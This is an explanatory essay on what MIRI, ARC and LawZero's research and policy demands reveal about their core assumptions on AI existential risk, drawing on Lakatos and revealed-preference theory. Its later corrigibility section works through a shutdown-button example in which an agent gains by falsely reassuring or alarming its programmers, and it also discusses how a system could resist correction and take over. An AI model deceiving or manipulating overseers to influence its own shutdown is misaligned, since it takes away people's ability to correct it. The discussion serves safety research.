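# What AI risk groups' research and policy demands show about their core assumptions

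## What a hard core is, and the three groups compared

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. A small number of organisations exist mainly to reduce that risk, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and LawZero. Their founders all think the danger is real, but the three groups spend their time and money on very different things. MIRI campaigns for an international stop to AI development, ARC does mathematical research on neural networks, and LawZero is trying to build a kind of AI that has no goals of its own.

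Each group has published its reasons for thinking AI dangerous, but its research projects and policy demands also rest on assumptions, which may differ from the published ones. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) used the term "hard core" for the assumptions that people working on a common project refuse to give up. The question is whether an outsider can identify a group's hard core from its research and policy demands, and whether that core matches the one the group states.

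### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the case for AI existential risk come down to the same chain of claims:

1. Developers build very capable AI, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give such a system the aims its developers intend. When a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, the usual word is misalignment.
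3. A misaligned system of this kind can resist correction. People try to retrain it or switch it off, and fail.
4. The result is a catastrophe. AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back (a takeover), and in the worst case everybody dies.

Step 1 is a forecast about technology and the firms that pay for it. The claim about aims in step 2 concerns machine learning. Developers train a system by rewarding or correcting its behaviour in situations they can set up. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in those situations, so developers can't tell from that behaviour alone which aim the system has learned. Step 3 depends on the claim that a system pursuing almost any aim has an incentive to stop people from switching it off or rewriting that aim, because it would achieve less of the aim if they did. Whether it could succeed depends on how capable it is and how careful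 its operators are. Step 4 covers a wide range of outcomes, and people who accept the first three steps still disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

The conclusion needs all four. In terms of probability, the chance of the whole chain is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If she instead gives step 2 a 10% chance and keeps the others at 80%, she ends up at about 5%. She might still think a 5% chance of losing everything is reason enough to spend her career working on a step she expects to turn out false.

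### MIRI, ARC and LawZero

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then came to think that the systems he hoped for might be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute had turned to finding and managing the risks. It took its present name in January 2013 and has its offices in Berkeley, California. It has always been small next to the AI companies. In April 2020 it announced its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years. For years its best-known research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should believe, decide and accept correction. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. Its main demand is now a halt, meaning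 an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI.

Paul Christiano, who had led work on the alignment of language models at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021, also in Berkeley. It is a small team of theorists. A separate group inside ARC, which tested models for dangerous abilities, became the independent organisation METR in 2023. ARC itself looks for methods that would show what information a neural network holds and explain why it behaves as it does, even where people cannot check its answers.

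LawZero is the newest of the three groups. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers. It aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not act in the world to pursue goals.

### Lakatos's account

Lakatos was trying to repair Karl Popper's theory that a theory is scientific if its supporters can name in advance an observation that would refute it. Lakatos thought this got the history of science wrong, because good scientists keep theories that observations contradict, and are often right to. He set out his alternative in an essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a conference volume he edited with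 Musgrave.

The essay illustrates this with an invented case. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's mechanics and law of gravitation, along with the accepted facts about the planets, to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet. The planet strays from that path. The physicist keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unknown second planet is pulling the first one off course. He works out its mass and orbit and asks an astronomer to look for it. It is too small for any existing telescope, so the astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one. Three years later, the new telescope shows nothing. The physicist then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, but a satellite sent to test this finds no cloud. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Either someone then thinks of another hypothesis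 or the case is forgotten in back issues of the journals, and in neither case does anyone count these results against Newton's theory.

The hard core here is Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Members of the research programme have decided not to give up these claims when evidence goes against them. The protective belt is the auxiliary claims that members revise so that they can keep the hard core. In this example, the physicist kept changing claims about how many planets there are, what lies between them and the telescope, and how well the instruments work. In an earlier version of the essay, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos wrote C for the core and B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄ for the successive belts. This notation makes it clear that scientists never test C alone, but test C with B₁, then C with B₂, and so on.

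The physicist is not making a logical mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that if the core and the belt together imply an observation that fails to occur, they cannot both be true. Logic alone does not show which of them is at fault. The entry adds that a hard core often has no observable consequences by itself. Newton's four laws, for example, cannot be used to predict what will appear in the night sky without the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies in it.

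Step 2 of the argument about AI is similar. It is the claim that training does not reliably give a superintelligence the intended aims, and on its own it implies nothing about how a particular chatbot will behave next week. To predict that, a person who holds step 2 has to add a claim about what can be inferred about stronger systems from weaker ones. If the chatbot then behaves well, she can revise the added claim and keep step 2. Her opponent can keep the opposing view in the same way when a chatbot behaves badly.

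Lakatos called the rule against directing refutations at the core the programme's negative heuristic. He thought a programme also needs a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about how to develop the belt, and in what order. His example is Newton, who began with a fixed, point-like sun and a single point-like planet. This contradicted Newton's own third law, so he let both bodies revolve around a common centre of gravity. He then added more planets that did not attract each other, gave the planets size, made them spin and wobble, and then let them attract each other. Lakatos says Newton started to look anxiously at the data only around that stage. Newton must have known that the early versions were false. Lakatos calls such a version a model, meaning one that a researcher knows she will have to replace, and more or less knows how to. By this account, theorists can work for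 years without much regard for experiments and still be doing reasonable science, which is relevant to MIRI's and ARC's mathematics.

Without some limit to this, any stubbornness would pass as science. Lakatos said a programme should keep predicting new facts, and some of those predictions should come true. He called such a programme progressive. In a degenerating programme, members only patch the belt after each failure, and they may then have to give up the core. The planet story is an awkward illustration because none of the predictions comes true in his telling, yet later in the same essay he describes it as a progressive case in which they all eventually do.

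His historical cases are better. William Prout claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but many measurements disagreed. The chemist Stas gave up on the idea in 1860. Marignac accepted that Stas's experiments were exact but would not call Prout refuted, since the methods behind the experiments might be imperfect. The methods were imperfect, because chemists had wrongly assumed that chemical means can separate any two pure elements. When Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption in the twentieth century, Prout's idea became a cornerstone of atomic theory. So a core can be vindicated after decades of bad results, for a reason its early defenders never thought of. At the time, there was no sure way to know whether Stas or Marignac was being sensible.

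This test works poorly for step 4 of the argument about AI, because nobody can wait for that step to happen to check a prediction. But the claims about aims and about resisting correction yield predictions about systems that already exist.

### Core, belief and working assumption

How a core becomes fixed matters most for comparing the three groups. According to the essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, a core is irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists". People decide to treat some claims as settled so that they can get on with the work, and they need not be more confident of those claims than of anything else. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), a talk for BBC radio, Lakatos pointed out that Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance, even though the law of gravitation was part of the core of his own programme. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom started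 from five postulates that contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism, for which there was good evidence. Lakatos describes those postulates as a hard core that Bohr adopted deliberately, while ignoring the contradiction for the time being. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, whom Lakatos quotes, made the general point that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement of fact and still follow it as a rule.

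A group can also be very confident of a belief that isn't part of its hard core. Everyone at MIRI is presumably more certain that computers will still exist in ten years than that training fails to instil the intended aims, but nobody would call the belief about computers part of MIRI's hard core.

Lakatos held that a theory's value does not depend on whether anyone believes it. Describing what groups assume requires a few more terms than he supplied. A group's *stated core* is the set of claims it says its case rests on. Its *revealed core* is the set of claims that its work and demands need to make sense, and that it keeps when the work changes. What members believe most firmly is separate from both, and is the hardest of the three for an outsider to find out.

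A claim belongs to a group's hard core only if the group keeps it when its work changes, because every project also needs assumptions that nobody is attached to. A *working assumption* is a claim someone adopts for a task, whether or not she thinks it is likely. A security team that plans for an intruder already inside the company network may well think there is none. Someone designing a test to catch AI models lying has to assume, while she works on it, that some model lies. Newton's fixed sun was a working assumption, and when it conflicted with his third law, he dropped it and kept the law. A single project seldom shows which kind of assumption it rests on, which is one of several reasons it is hard to infer belief from action. The best evidence is what a group keeps when it changes course.

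The three groups offer unequal amounts of evidence about their hard cores. MIRI has existed for 26 years and has changed its main activity more than once, so there is a long record of what it kept and what it dropped. ARC has existed for five years and LawZero for only sixteen months. Lakatos remarks in a footnote that a hard core forms slowly, through trial and error, so LawZero may not have a settled core yet, and any judgement about it is provisional.

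If the three groups have different cores, evidence against one need not count against the others, though public argument often treats people who worry about AI extinction as holding a single theory. Suppose MIRI's core is that nobody will learn to control the aims of AI systems before the systems become too capable to stop. Suppose ARC's is that theorists can discover a general method for finding out what a network knows, and LawZero's is that the danger comes from AI pursuing goals, which intelligence does not require. Someone could hold any one of these and accept all four steps as a description of where AI development is heading. A proof that ARC's method cannot exist would then refute ARC's core and, if anything, strengthen MIRI's case. An experiment in which a system built without goals developed them anyway would seriously undermine LawZero's plan without affecting ARC's search. If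 the three instead share a core, evidence against it would count against all of them, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence of the danger than three separate lines of reasoning would be.

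## What a choice of work shows about belief

People often judge what an AI safety group believes by looking at what it works on. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, so its researchers must expect simpler methods to fail. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so its staff must think that nobody will learn to control AI systems in time. Both inferences have the same form. If W is the group's work and A is an assumption behind it, the argument runs:

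1. The group chose W over other work that it knew it could do.
2. It chose W because it expected W to do more good.
3. W is the best choice only if A is true.
4. So the group holds A fixed, meaning that it treats A as settled when it makes plans.

Bengio himself argued this way in October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that the heads of the big AI companies do not act like leaders who truly believe they have a choice. He then listed the pressures on them, including shareholders, profit and the fear that China or a rival company will get there first. Those pressures could lead an executive who knows he could stop to act the same way, so the actions are poor evidence of what he believes.

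### Who chose the work, and why

An organisation's work reflects the choices of many people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he hardly ever tells anyone what to work on, because researchers will work on what they are going to work on. Arb Research quotes the remark as a reason not to treat OpenAI as a single agent. ARC is much smaller, and its founder's opinion probably has more influence there. People who think his approach is hopeless are also unlikely to apply.

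A group's choice of work depends on its options as well as its beliefs. If a group worked on mathematics in 2015 and ran campaigns in 2026, it may have changed its mind about the technical problem and lost faith in the mathematical approach, or it may have kept the same view of the problem and noticed that politicians had started to listen.

People also take jobs for reasons other than the good they expect to do. Bengio's letter quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, on the colleagues who stayed. Coxon told *Time* that there was an atmosphere of near resignation, in which his colleagues accepted that the race was going on and tried to make their own work as safe as they could, even when they thought there was a decent chance of it all spiralling out of control. Anyone judging them by their jobs would have thought they weren't very worried. This is one departing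 employee's account of what others thought, but it is at least a plausible case of people working on something they fear.

### Probability multiplied by value

Even if a group did choose its work for the good it expected to do, there is a problem with the claim that W is the best choice only if A is true. Suppose a researcher can join project X or project Y. Project X cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the alignment problem is easy, and does nothing if it is hard. Project Y cuts the risk by 10 points if the problem is hard, and does nothing if it is easy. Let p be the probability she gives to "hard". Then she expects:

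- from X, a cut of (1 − p) × 1 points
- from Y, a cut of p × 10 points

Y is better whenever 10p > 1 − p, which means whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is hard expects 1 point from Y and 0.9 from X, so she joins Y. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects 9 points from Y and 0.1 from X, so he also joins Y. An outsider who knows what both projects would achieve can conclude only that each of them puts the chance above 9%. The outsider learns much more if a third person joins X, because that person must put the chance below 9%.

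Project Y is in fact the best choice only if the problem is hard. The researcher who sees only a 10% chance that it is hard still chooses Project Y, so the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Her choice shows only that she gives A more than some minimum probability, which depends on the payoffs.

The outsider usually doesn't know the payoffs either. In general, the value that a chooser expects from W is

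V(W) = Σ P(s) × V(W, s),

where s runs over the possible scenarios, P(s) is how likely she thinks each one is, and V(W, s) is how much good W would do in it. Her choice depends only on the products. Take another researcher, who thinks the problem is hard with probability 50%, that X would cut the risk by 1.8 points if it is easy, and that Y would cut it by 2 points if it is hard. She expects 0.9 points from X and 1 point from Y, exactly like the researcher at 10%. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching which of these projects they join. One is pessimistic about the problem, and the other is optimistic about what project Y could do in the unlikely case that it is needed.

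### Revealed preference

Economists have long argued about this kind of inference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that did not rely on utility as a psychological quantity. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she has revealed a preference for apples, and the economist need not ask what goes on in her head. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used choices between bets to identify beliefs as well. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than heads.

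Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets works only if the prize is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the event happens. Suppose a homeowner can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if her house burns down this year and one that has a 1% chance of paying $100. She might take the fire ticket because she would need the money more after a fire, even if she thinks a fire is less than 1% likely. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. An economist might have to ask the homeowner what she would prefer in situations she will never face, and rely on her answers.

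Human extinction is an extreme case of state-dependent utility, because a ticket that pays $1,000 if everyone dies is worth nothing to its owner. One way to reduce the problem is to look for bets on earlier events that a person thinks would make extinction more or less likely, since money would still have its usual value when they pay out.

In *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, the economist Eduardo Zambrano considers an observer who sees a person's sequence of actions but knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs. He proves that any such sequence is consistent with maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. A group could do mathematics for ten years and then campaign for two, and some set of beliefs and values would make every step sensible. So an outsider needs other information before a group's history can count for or against any claim about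 its beliefs.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would suit them better. A researcher might campaign for a halt because she thinks the public deserves to hear her opinion, whatever the campaign's chances. The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), concluding that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He accepts that economics should be testable, but doesn't think this requires economists to avoid all mention of what people believe and want.

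The difficulty behind this criticism is that a choice depends on both belief and preference. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* gives an example. A man watches a coin land heads six times in a row, then chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the opposite. If he believes in the gambler's fallacy, he thinks the other side is due, so he has arranged to get blueberries in the case he thinks more likely, which means he prefers them. But if he just likes betting on a change, his choices don't show which fruit he prefers. The observer needs a theory of his beliefs to find out his tastes. For AI safety groups it is usually the reverse, and the observer needs to know what a group values, and what it thinks its work could achieve, to find out how likely it thinks a scenario is.

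Some philosophers and economists still defend the view that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against this revival, beginning with the two most common objections. One concerns belief, and the other concerns causality: a preference can't explain somebody's choices if it is only a pattern in them. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the view behaviourism. On their description, a behaviourist treats beliefs and preferences as redescriptions of how people tend to behave, while a mentalist takes them to be as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly. For a behaviourist, "ARC believes A" could only mean that ARC behaves as if A were true, and it would make no sense to ask whether its researchers really believe it. Mentalists can ask that question, but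 they have to accept that people's work may be misleading evidence of what they believe.

### Other reasons for choosing a project

Even someone who cares only about reducing risk has reasons to pick a project that have little to do with the likelihood of A.

A person's choice of work depends partly on skill. A good mathematician may believe that the average person would do five times as much good in policy work as in mathematics, and still do more good herself as a mathematician if she would be a terrible lobbyist.

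Money also affects which projects exist. In his October letter, Bengio says the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month. Governments that pay for safe-by-design AI will expect LawZero to build it, so Bengio couldn't simply spend the money on another approach if he came to prefer one. Funders also choose which founders to support, so the groups that outsiders can observe partly reflect what donors found convincing.

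Researchers also prefer problems on which they can make progress. A researcher may think that politics will decide the outcome and still work on neural networks because she can see what to do next.

Neglectedness, meaning how few other people are working on something, can matter even more. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which is mostly done by teams at AI companies who adjust how their models respond, and that between one and ten do the kind of research ARC does. Suppose iterative alignment helps only if the problem is easy, ARC's research helps equally much but only if the problem is hard, and an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. An eleventh person in a ten-person field would then do about 50 times as much good if the problem is hard as one more person in a 500-person field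 would do if it is easy. Joining the small field would do more good on average whenever the chance that the problem is hard was above 1/51, or about 2%. These returns are invented, but they show how easily somebody might spend a career on a scenario she considers very unlikely.

Finally, people may work on a project as insurance against an outcome they consider unlikely. *Returning to ARC* explains why Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. He also thinks the AI safety community undervalues such work. In a footnote, he adds that the large majority of alignment research should go into building scientific understanding, with a bit of effort left for fundamentally new methods. It would therefore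 be wrong to infer from his job that he expects existing methods to fail.

### When the work shapes the belief

People's work can also shape their beliefs, as Bengio says his did, whereas everything above assumes that the beliefs come first. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that AI researchers were building something unsafe. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he believed whatever allowed him to carry on with research he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to spend the rest of his life on reducing the risks.

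In 2015, an outsider could have correctly guessed from Bengio's research that he thought the danger was remote. By his own account, though, doing the research led him to think it was safe, whereas the argument from work to belief requires that the belief came first. His earlier confidence is therefore poor evidence about AI itself, since he would have felt much the same if the danger had been close.

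Bengio describes his own motives from years ago in a letter that asks other researchers to consider whether they are making the same mistake. The story suits his purpose, but it is probably true in outline, because it doesn't flatter him and he didn't have to tell it. His later career better fits the ordinary order, in which belief comes before the choice of work. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out and founded LawZero about two and a half years later. When an outsider can date both a change of belief and a change of work, their order gives some indication of which caused the other.

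The same pressure must exist at organisations that try to reduce AI risk. Someone who has spent fifteen years working on a danger, and whose friendships and salary depend on that work, has reasons to keep believing in the danger. Bengio now writes that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that remains under human control. He may have good evidence for that, but he has also just built an organisation around this path and is trying to recruit for it, so his confidence adds little to whatever evidence he has.

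### Nate Soares's retirement savings

Private decisions might be better evidence of belief than jobs. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that he does not save for retirement. He said he has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google but has not contributed to it for a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%.

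His decade without 401(k) contributions is the weakest evidence. Employees who leave a company generally can't keep contributing to its 401(k), so almost every former Google engineer has stopped contributing to Google's plan. The engineer's plain statement that he isn't saving for retirement now is better evidence.

Suppose a saver expects a dollar put aside today to be worth 1.5 times as much to her in old age, as long as she is alive and money still buys things. If p is the chance that AI kills her first, she should save when 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or when p is below 1/3. If she stops saving for this reason, she must put the chance above 1/3. But if she values the saved dollar only 10% more than a dollar today, she should stop as soon as p is above 1/11. So the inference again depends on a payoff that outsiders don't know. It also depends on how much she already has, because the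 first few thousand dollars of savings would make a big difference to a poor pensioner, while someone with a good income and retirement savings from a past job at Google can afford to skip them.

Soares's decision not to save for retirement is better evidence of his probabilities than his job is. If a halt would save everyone alive, campaigning for one makes sense even at a fairly small chance of extinction. Retirement savings affect only his own comfort, so not saving makes sense only if that chance is much larger. If he privately thought it was 2%, he would be giving up a comfortable old age for almost nothing. His behaviour therefore suggests that he means what he says about the risk. It is not evidence for the exact figure of 50% or the ten-year horizon, because the value of a pension depends on the chance of catastrophe at any time before he is old.

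Soares's decision not to save also doesn't show which parts of the argument for AI risk he is sure of. A person who expected a nuclear war would stop saving too. So might someone who agrees with Elon Musk's argument that AI, robotics and energy could produce so much wealth that conventional retirement savings matter less. Outsiders can distinguish Soares from someone who expects abundance only because he gives his reasons and works to stop what he fears. He told Thompson that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it.

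Soares is also only one person, and MIRI could keep to its plans even if he were more worried than his colleagues.

### An attempt to classify research agendas

Arb Research has tried to classify research by the assumptions behind it. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. For many agendas, the reviewers give a "target case", their best guess at how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to help with. The scheme comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real thinking, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, hide messages in their output and deceive people without any practice. The pessimistic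 case lies in between. Many entries are instead labelled "average" and a few "mixed", but the review's notes on method don't define either label.

The reviewers also record whether an agenda mainly involves engineering, the study of a model's behaviour, the study of its internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy. These are the entries that concern the three groups most closely:

| Agenda | Connection | Target case | Estimated full-time staff |
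|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | ARC's main research | Worst case | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Bengio's plan for LawZero | Pessimistic | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | LawZero, among many others | Worst case | 10–100 |
| Tiling agents | A topic that MIRI studied early on | Worst case | 1–10 |

"Tiling agents" is the study of how a system could rewrite itself without losing its goals. The reviewers left out policy, so MIRI's campaign for a halt doesn't appear in their review. LawZero gets two different labels, depending on which agenda one takes to be its own.

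The reviewers describe the target case as a measure of an agenda's "implied optimism", but they define it as the situation the work is meant for, which may not be the situation the researchers expect. They label ARC's research "worst case", although ARC's director thinks existing methods will more likely hold than break down. People can prepare for a bad case without expecting it, as a town does when it buys a fire engine, so the label better describes a working assumption than a belief.

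The review's description of iterative alignment comes closer to a list of assumptions. It includes the claims that language models don't seem very dangerous, that progress will be smooth, that deception is hard for a model that has never practised it, and that training a model towards what people want will also steer it away from what they don't. But the reviewers wrote this list themselves, by working out what would have to be true for the method to be enough. Many of the 500 people who use the method may think it will only be part of the solution.

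A second classification, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), is more useful for comparing the groups. It uses a list of core problems drawn up by David Dalrymple, who works on guaranteed-safe AI. The reviewers guessed which of these problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They matched 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and only six to the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction. They matched ARC's research, Scientist AI and tiling agents all to the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations. This is close to step 2 of the argument for AI risk, the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. But the reviewers also matched many unrelated agendas to this problem, so the overlap is weak evidence that the three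 groups have a common core.

The reviewers say they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They used language models to collect and sort links, then checked the results by hand, sent the draft to ten friends and asked 50 researchers for a quick review, but errors remained. A commenter from the research company AE Studio pointed out that three papers listed under the company's agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and that a listed critique did not seem to exist. The estimate of one to ten people for Scientist AI also looks low for an organisation that started with more than a dozen researchers. The classification is a useful guide to what groups work on, but two hours of reading by a non-specialist is not enough to establish what they believe.

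### Three checks

An outsider can still learn something about a group's core from its work. Three questions help.

If a group would have good reasons to continue its work after learning that assumption A was false, the work doesn't depend on A. For example, an AI that predicts the results of experiments would be valuable to scientists even if ordinary AI agents were harmless. Building one is therefore not enough to show that LawZero thinks agents are dangerous, and an outsider would have to look at which features LawZero spends extra money or effort to include. If the work would be pointless without A, then A is at least a working assumption, and the group must think it has some chance of being true. That chance may be small, as it is for the researcher who puts it at 10%.

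The best of the three checks for a hard core is whether a group still holds A after changing its work. A belief that someone holds because it suits her job is likely to weaken when she leaves the job, as Bengio's account of his own career suggests. If a group changes its methods, staff and funders but keeps A, none of those is a good explanation of why it holds A. The check works only if the group had a real opportunity to drop A. For instance, nearly everyone who works on AI risk expects AI to become much more capable, so it isn't unusual for a group to keep expecting this after a change of plan. The check also can't be applied to a group that hasn't changed its work yet.

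What a group gives up to act on A is evidence of how likely it thinks A is. Suppose it gives up something worth c for a benefit worth g that it will get only if A is true. This makes sense when p × g is greater than c, where p is the probability the group gives to A, so the group must think that p is greater than c/g. A large sacrifice for a modest benefit therefore means that the group is confident of A. But people who think they might save humanity will put g so high that even an enormous sacrifice shows only that they give A at least a small probability. Sacrifices are therefore most informative when the possible benefit is limited, as with a pension. Some groups give up very little to act on A, such as those that take a funder's money for work that assumes it. A group that turns down a large grant because the work would assume that A is false has given up a lot.

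## MIRI's mathematical research on ideal agents

MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, according to its own history (MIRI, 2024). It announced a plan for this research on 23 December 2014 in a blog post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to write down beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it. They assumed that the first version of the agent would contain mistakes.

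### Why the theory had to come first

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features the researchers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough, since a superintelligence could find strategies its programmers had never imagined. They wanted people to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system should solve it. Nobody could explain why a system works before it existed, but theorists could start defining the problem at once.

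MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about the ideal player can say what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate.

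Soares and Fallenstein also explained that they chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, which they called absolutely crucial, because plenty of researchers already worked on it. So MIRI's work on decision theory does not show that it thought bad decision theory was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

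### The main problems

Four of the six topics in the plan are about reasoning:

- **World-models.** The standard theory of ideal learning puts the learner outside the world it studies. A real AI is part of that world and runs on hardware it could alter. It may also have goals that no longer fit its picture of the world. If its designers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, it needs some way to recognise diamond after it replaces atoms with quantum physics.
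- **Decision theory.** In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The two will make the same choice, yet standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, so both lose.
- **Logical uncertainty.** A reasoner may know exactly how a machine works and still not have had time to calculate what it will do. Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of ignorance.
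- **Trust in successor systems.** An AI that designs a smarter AI cannot check in advance what the new one would do in every situation, because then the new one would not be smarter. It would like to argue that its successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound. In formal logic, an agent that trusts itself in this way runs into contradictions related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

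The fifth topic is corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that accepts correction. The last is value specification. If programmers train an AI on examples of happy people labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits the examples may favour mechanical dolls that look happy. The AI could also work out what its programmers meant and still not act on it, just as people know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway.

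### Corrigibility and the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem of correction to a shutdown button. An agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts a second time. The programmers have written a utility function, U_N, which gives a number to each outcome and is a first attempt at stating their goals. It may contain errors, which is why they want the button. A separate function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

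1. shuts down when the programmers press the button
2. has no incentive to stop them from pressing it
3. has no incentive to make them press it
4. builds other agents only if those also obey the button
5. otherwise pursues U_N.

The obvious approach is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The trouble is choosing how much a shutdown should be worth. In this invented example, the last three columns give the total value the agent expects when a shutdown is worth 0, 10 or 20 points:

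| Agent's first action | Chance of a press | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reassure the programmers falsely | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

An agent that gets nothing for shutting down does best by deceiving the programmers to keep itself running. If a shutdown is worth 20 points, it does best by frightening them into pressing the shutdown button, perhaps by causing real harm. It works normally only when a shutdown is worth about as much as continuing to run. The programmers don't know in advance how much continuing is worth, and that value changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

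Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception doesn't solve this, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

A better idea came from Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI's best response would be to seize the detonator or deal with the guard. Armstrong's solution was to make the AI indifferent to the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

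f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If the programmers press the button, the agent expects E[U_S | press, a] + f(a), where E stands for the expected value. This equals E[U_N | no press, a], which is what the agent expects if they don't press it, so the chance of a press no longer affects its choice. In the example above, working normally is now worth 10 and both forms of manipulation are worth 9, however likely a press is. The agent also shuts down when told to, because by then f(a) is a fixed number and only U_S affects what it does next.

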